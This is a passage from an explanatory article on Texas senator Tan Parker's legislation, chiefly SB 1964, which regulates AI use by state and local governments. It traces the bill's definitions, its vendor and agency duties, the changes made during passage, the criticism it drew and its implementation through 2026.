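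A Texas corporation with its main office elsewhere can qualify under the law by listing on an exchange based in the state, which gives companies a reason to use the new Dallas exchanges.

Parker joined the board of Southland Holdings the day before his office issued its statement on the signing. Southland was a Delaware corporation at the time, so it could not have used SB 1057 without reincorporating in Texas.

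### Other bills

Parker continued his House work on human trafficking by filing a bill on the subject in February 2023, according to the Texas Senate's *Press Room Archives*. The archive also records a success that year, the designation of June 2 as Italian Heritage Day in Texas. In 2025 he held a press conference on trafficking and filed bills to create a state homeland security division and to ban the dismemberment and leasing of unclaimed bodies. The announcements don't show whether these bills passed.

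Community Impact credits Parker with helping pass Senate Bill 2929, which lets officials at school sports events eject unruly spectators without a warning. It also names Parker as a sponsor of the Dementia Prevention and Research Institute of Texas, for which the state set aside $3 billion, but it doesn't distinguish the legislation's writers from its supporters. Parker also worked on a constitutional amendment to give a property tax exemption to the surviving spouses of veterans who died of service-connected conditions. Voters approved it in November 2025.

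Several other bills stalled or have less complete records. SB 2166, on testing vote-counting machines, passed the Senate on April 16, 2025, and cleared a House committee a month later, according to LegiPlex's *Nathaniel Parker Authored & Sponsored Legislation*, which uses Parker's given name. The same source shows no Senate vote on SB 2171, about how public schools handle grievances. LegiPlex's *Nathaniel Parker 2025* also shows no Senate vote on SB 2164, which would have given employers a franchise tax credit for helping workers pay for child care.

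## How did Parker come to work on AI policy, and what came of it?

### From blockchain to the AI council

Parker's work on technology policy began with blockchain, the kind of shared digital ledger that underlies Bitcoin. He wrote two laws on it in the 2021 session, his last in the House. House Bill 4474 brought virtual currency into Texas commercial law and defined when a person has control of it, which matters to buyers. House Bill 1576 created a work group to study the blockchain industry and recommend state policy.

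Two years later the Legislature again began with a study, this time of AI. Capriglione wrote House Bill 2060, which created the Texas AI Advisory Council, and Parker sponsored it in the Senate. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 88th Legislative Regular Session* (2023) estimated that the bill would cost almost nothing. Patrick then appointed Parker to the council's Senate seat, and Parker and Capriglione became co-chairs.

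The council had seven members: the two legislators, the head of DIR, and four people the governor appointed for their knowledge of AI, ethics, law enforcement and constitutional rights. The council was to study the AI systems that state agencies built, bought or used. It was also to review agencies' inventories of automated decision systems and judge whether Texas needed a code of ethics for AI.

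DIR, the Department of Transportation, the Texas Workforce Commission and the Teacher Retirement System told the council on March 21, 2024, how they were using AI and what difficulties they had met, according to the Texas Senate's *Texas AI Advisory Council Advances AI Governance* (2024), a press release from Parker's office. Parker said in the release that the testimony would help shape the code of ethics.

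The council disbanded at the start of 2025. StateScoop's *Texas governor names AI advisory board members* calls SB 1964 an outgrowth of the council's work, and the code of ethics and the inventories both reappear in the law.

### Which AI systems does SB 1964 cover?

Parker filed SB 1964 on March 5, 2025, and Capriglione sponsored it in the House. The Senate passed it 31–0 and the House 104–6, and the Senate accepted the House's changes 30–1. It became law on June 20, according to FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, and took effect on September 1.

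Some of the law's duties apply to every AI system that a public body uses. The heavier ones apply only to a "heightened scrutiny artificial intelligence system," which the enrolled text, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, defines in three steps:

- A consequential decision is one with "a material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether, or on what terms, a person gets a government service.
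- A controlling factor is either the principal basis for such a decision or something capable of changing its outcome. An AI output is the principal basis if staff act on it without human review or without meaningful consideration.
- A heightened scrutiny system is one "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision on its own or to act as a controlling factor in one.

Four kinds of system are exempt: those intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished, do preparatory work for an assessment, or detect patterns in past decisions.

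The definition covers only access to government services, so it probably excludes software that helps police choose whom to investigate or an agency choose whom to hire. The word "intended" probably also excludes a general chatbot that a caseworker consults without the agency having planned it. The exemption for preparatory work could be the most important of the four, because a program that summarizes an applicant's file seems to qualify even though a summary that omits a key document could easily change the decision.

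### How the law would work in a benefits office

Suppose the Texas Workforce Commission, which pays unemployment benefits, bought software that scores claims for signs of fraud, and staff relied on the score when they denied claims. Because the score could change the outcome, the software would be a heightened scrutiny system even if a person made every final decision. Software that only copied dates from a form into a database would probably be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task.

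For the fraud software, the law would require the following:

1. Before using it, the commission would assess and document its known security risks, performance and transparency measures. It would do so again after any material change to the software, its data or its intended use.
2. The commission or the vendor would write an impact assessment covering risks of unlawful harm, the system's limitations and the handling of information.
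3. The commission would list the software in its inventory for DIR, with its purpose and safeguards and an account of how it supported the agency's strategic plan.
4. The commission would put a standard notice on the application and website, describing the system, its data sources and the measures taken to protect privacy.
5. A claimant who suspected unlawful treatment could complain through a page on the attorney general's website and ask DIR for an explanation.

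All of this would be in addition to two sets of rules from DIR that state agencies and local governments must adopt, a code of ethics for all AI systems and minimum standards for heightened scrutiny systems. Both sets of rules must follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023 to help organizations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. Companies and governments elsewhere use the framework voluntarily, but Texas has made it the basis of binding rules for its own public bodies.

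The claimant's protection has limits. "Unlawful harm" means harm to a member of a legally protected class in violation of law, so the term covers discrimination but not errors by software that wrongly rejects people regardless of class. An agency might still note such errors under "system limitations" in its impact assessment, but the claimant couldn't read them because the law exempts these assessments from public records requests. SB 1964 itself also doesn't give the claimant a right to have a person reconsider the decision. The code of ethics must cover redress, but the law leaves the details to DIR.

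### How a vendor can lose a contract

The attorney general would decide, in consultation with DIR, whether the vendor of the fraud software had broken the law, and if so would send the vendor written notice. If the vendor does not respond or fix the problem within 30 days, the agency sends a second notice warning that it intends to void the contract. If the violation remains after another 30 days, the agency may void the contract and owes the vendor nothing further.

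If a vendor loses more than one contract in this way, DIR must refer it to the comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, who may bar it from all state contracts.

Each step gives the vendor time, and the last two are optional, so only a stubborn or careless vendor is likely to lose a contract. SB 1964 also sets no fines. If an agency breaks the rules, the attorney general's main remedy is to sue for a court order to stop it.

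In return, the law offers vendors a testing program, or sandbox, which DIR must run. Public bodies can use it to try out a vendor's AI system for a limited time without complying with every rule that would normally apply. Vendors' applications must describe the system, assess its potential effects on the public and include a plan for dealing with any harm that testing reveals. Vendors and the public bodies then report to DIR every quarter.

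### What changed on the way to passage

The Texas Legislature's filed text, the Senate's *Committee Substitute for S.B. No. 1964* (2025) and the enrolled law differ in several ways:

| Subject | Filed, March 2025 | Senate version, April 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling factor | Principal basis for a decision and able to change its outcome | Either one is enough | Either one is enough |
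| Code of ethics | For users of heightened scrutiny systems | For users of any AI system | For users of any AI system |
| Impact assessments | Any AI system, twice a year | Any AI system, no set interval | Heightened scrutiny systems only, no set interval |
| Disclosure to the public | Any AI system, by agencies and vendors | Public-facing systems unless the AI is obvious, by agencies and vendors | Public-facing systems unless the AI is obvious, by agencies only |
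| Local governments' reviews of heightened scrutiny systems | Go to DIR | Go to DIR | Go to DIR on request |
| Advisory board, sandbox, complaint page, standard notices, voiding of contracts | Included | Included | Included |

The first row matters most. Read literally, the filed bill would have left out any system whose output a person meaningfully considered before deciding, including the fraud software in the example if staff took their reviews seriously. Senators closed this gap in committee, which considerably expanded the class of heightened scrutiny systems.

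The House loosened the requirements further. Its committee substitute limited impact assessments to heightened scrutiny systems and dropped the vendors' duty to disclose. On the House floor, Capriglione added a clause that lets public hospitals satisfy the notice requirement with a general statement in patients' consent forms. The clause used the abbreviation "AI," and Parker filed a resolution, the Texas Legislature's *S.C.R. No. 55*, to have the clerk spell it out.

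Texas Policy Research's *SB 1964* wrongly says that the committee substitute removed the advisory board, the sandbox, the complaint page, the public notices, the impact assessments and the power to void contracts. All of them are in both committees' substitutes and in the law. The page correctly reports that the inventories survived. Those are in the bill's first four sections, while everything it lists as removed is in the fifth, so the error may have come from comparing incomplete texts. The same page later criticizes the bill for creating an advisory board and a sandbox and for threatening vendors with the loss of their contracts.

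### Was it too costly, or too hard on vendors?

Texas Policy Research recommended a no vote on the bill because of its cost, the burdens on vendors and the growth of government. The error doesn't refute these objections, since they concern things the law does contain.

The group relied on the Legislative Budget Board's cost estimate of $7.28 million over the first two years and about $4 million a year after that, including ten new employees at DIR. Of the two-year total, $4 million is for the sandbox's computing, testing and data work, not counting the three employees who would run it. Most of the money would therefore go to helping agencies and vendors try out AI, and much less to regulating them. The estimate leaves out what agencies would spend on the assessments they have to carry out, so the full cost to the state is probably somewhat higher.

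Texas Policy Research also argued that reporting, disclosure and ethics rules would discourage small companies from selling to the government, since larger ones can more easily absorb the expense. That is plausible for a small firm with a heightened scrutiny product. But the final law requires less of vendors than the version Parker filed, and it allows either the agency or the vendor to write the impact assessment, so a small vendor's burden will depend largely on which of them the contract makes responsible.

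The third objection was that the bill gave DIR too much power. In *Texas Lawmakers Tackle AI*, Texas Policy Research called for "legislative control, and strong limits on executive power." The concern has some basis, because legislators set the subjects that the code and standards must cover but left DIR to write nearly all of the content. The alternative, putting detailed technical rules in statute, would suit AI poorly because legislators can normally revise statutes only every second year.

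Parker responded to worries about overregulation by saying that the bill focused on the riskiest uses of AI. StateScoop quotes him as saying that "narrowing our scope to higher-risk AI" would leave room for innovation in ordinary, low-risk systems. The final law fits that description better than the Senate's version, which would have required impact assessments for every AI system. However, the law's code of ethics and inventories still apply to low-risk systems.

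### What Parker has said about AI

Parker announced the bill in a press release from his Senate office, *Senator Tan Parker Introduces Legislation* (2025). "This is the new space race," he said, adding that Texas needed rules that would encourage innovation. He told the Senate Business and Commerce Committee that Texas would lead the nation in AI. He also expected AI to cut the cost of government and improve its services.

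Parker also said that AI should be "a tool to support, not replace, human judgment" when governments make important decisions about people. In the release he said SB 1964 "ensures meaningful human engagement." That overstates the law, which doesn't stop agencies from letting software decide cases alone. The law classes such software as a heightened scrutiny system and requires the agency to assess it, document it and tell the public about it. Any stricter requirement would have to come from DIR's code, which must address human oversight.

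The release also presents alignment with NIST's framework as a way to avoid "a national patchwork" of rules. This is not a position on federal preemption, the proposal that Congress should override state AI laws. A legislator can support following a federal guide and still want the state to keep its own authority, as many do. In his published remarks on SB 1964 and the council, Parker discussed efficiency, privacy, civil liberties and competition, but not preemption, the growth of data centers or the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

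### Two related laws

SB 1964 governs AI in Texas state and local government. Capriglione's broader law of the same year, *H.B. No. 149*, also covers private companies that develop or deploy AI in the state, and it carries civil penalties. Senator Charles Schwertner, not Parker, sponsored it in the Senate.

Parker did sponsor another of Capriglione's bills, House Bill 2818, which, according to Texas 2036's *Strengthening Texas’ Digital Infrastructure* (2025), created a division within DIR to help agencies adopt AI. Texas Policy Research's *HB 2818* puts its cost at about $8.1 million over two years, including nine new employees. Together, HB 2818 and SB 1964 made DIR the main promoter of AI in state government and put it in charge of writing the rules for using it. Combining these roles lets the people writing the rules see what agencies need, but it could also make DIR reluctant to find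 fault with projects it helped start.

### What has happened since the law took effect

Abbott has appointed all eight members of the Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board, which SB 1964 created to advise agencies. Six are state officials, including the chief information officers of several agencies, the criminal justice department's chief financial officer and the public counsel who represents insurance customers. The other two are Jaclyn Beerens of CGI, a Canadian information technology company, and Josh Chacona of Snowflake, which sells cloud data storage.

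The board's purpose differs from the earlier council's. It shares information among agencies, looks for ways to use AI to cut paperwork and speed up purchasing, and recommends eliminating rules that restrict AI innovation. As filed, Parker's bill targeted only rules that "unnecessarily" restrict it, but a committee removed the word. Unlike the council, the board reserves no seats for experts in ethics or constitutional rights. Both of its public members come from the technology industry, so it is better suited to spreading AI through state government than to questioning how agencies use it.

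DIR's board adopted the code of ethics and the minimum standards in February 2026, according to GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work*. The code covers generative AI (which produces text or images), agents that carry out tasks on their own, and other intelligent automation. DIR expected state agencies to adopt their own ethics policies by August.

DIR has also published the standard public notice, called "AI System Facts." Agencies do not have to send completed notices to DIR for review, so an inaccurate or missing one may go undetected unless somebody complains.

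The inventories are further along. DIR added questions to its 2026 review of agencies' technology about which applications use AI, whether any involve heightened scrutiny systems, and what each agency has done about the risks. Every agency took part. DIR expected to finish its report in the fall, and the answers should give Texas a much better idea of how many high-risk systems its government runs.

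By early May, DIR had also certified 57 AI training programs for public employees and turned down 21. A separate provision of state law, not SB 1964, requires the annual training, but the new advisory board helps DIR certify the programs.

DIR is asking the 2027 Legislature for about $7.1 million for AI over two years, according to GovTech's *DIR LAR Shows Shift From Cybersecurity Expansion to AI*. The money would cover governance, training, sandbox programs, support for the advisory bodies and help for agencies adopting AI, which is roughly the work of SB 1964 and HB 2818 together. The request comes to about $3.6 million a year, well below the original estimates of about $9 million a year for the two laws combined. Either the work has turned out cheaper than the budget board expected, or DIR plans to do less of it.

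Two reports to the Legislature were due by November 30, 2026. The DIR report covers the sandbox, including how many vendors and public bodies have joined and the results of their tests. The attorney general's report covers the complaints people have made through the web page, how his office resolved them and whether it acted against any vendor or agency. SB 1964 required the page to open only "as soon as practicable" after September 1, 2025, so the first complaint figures may cover much less than the law's first year.
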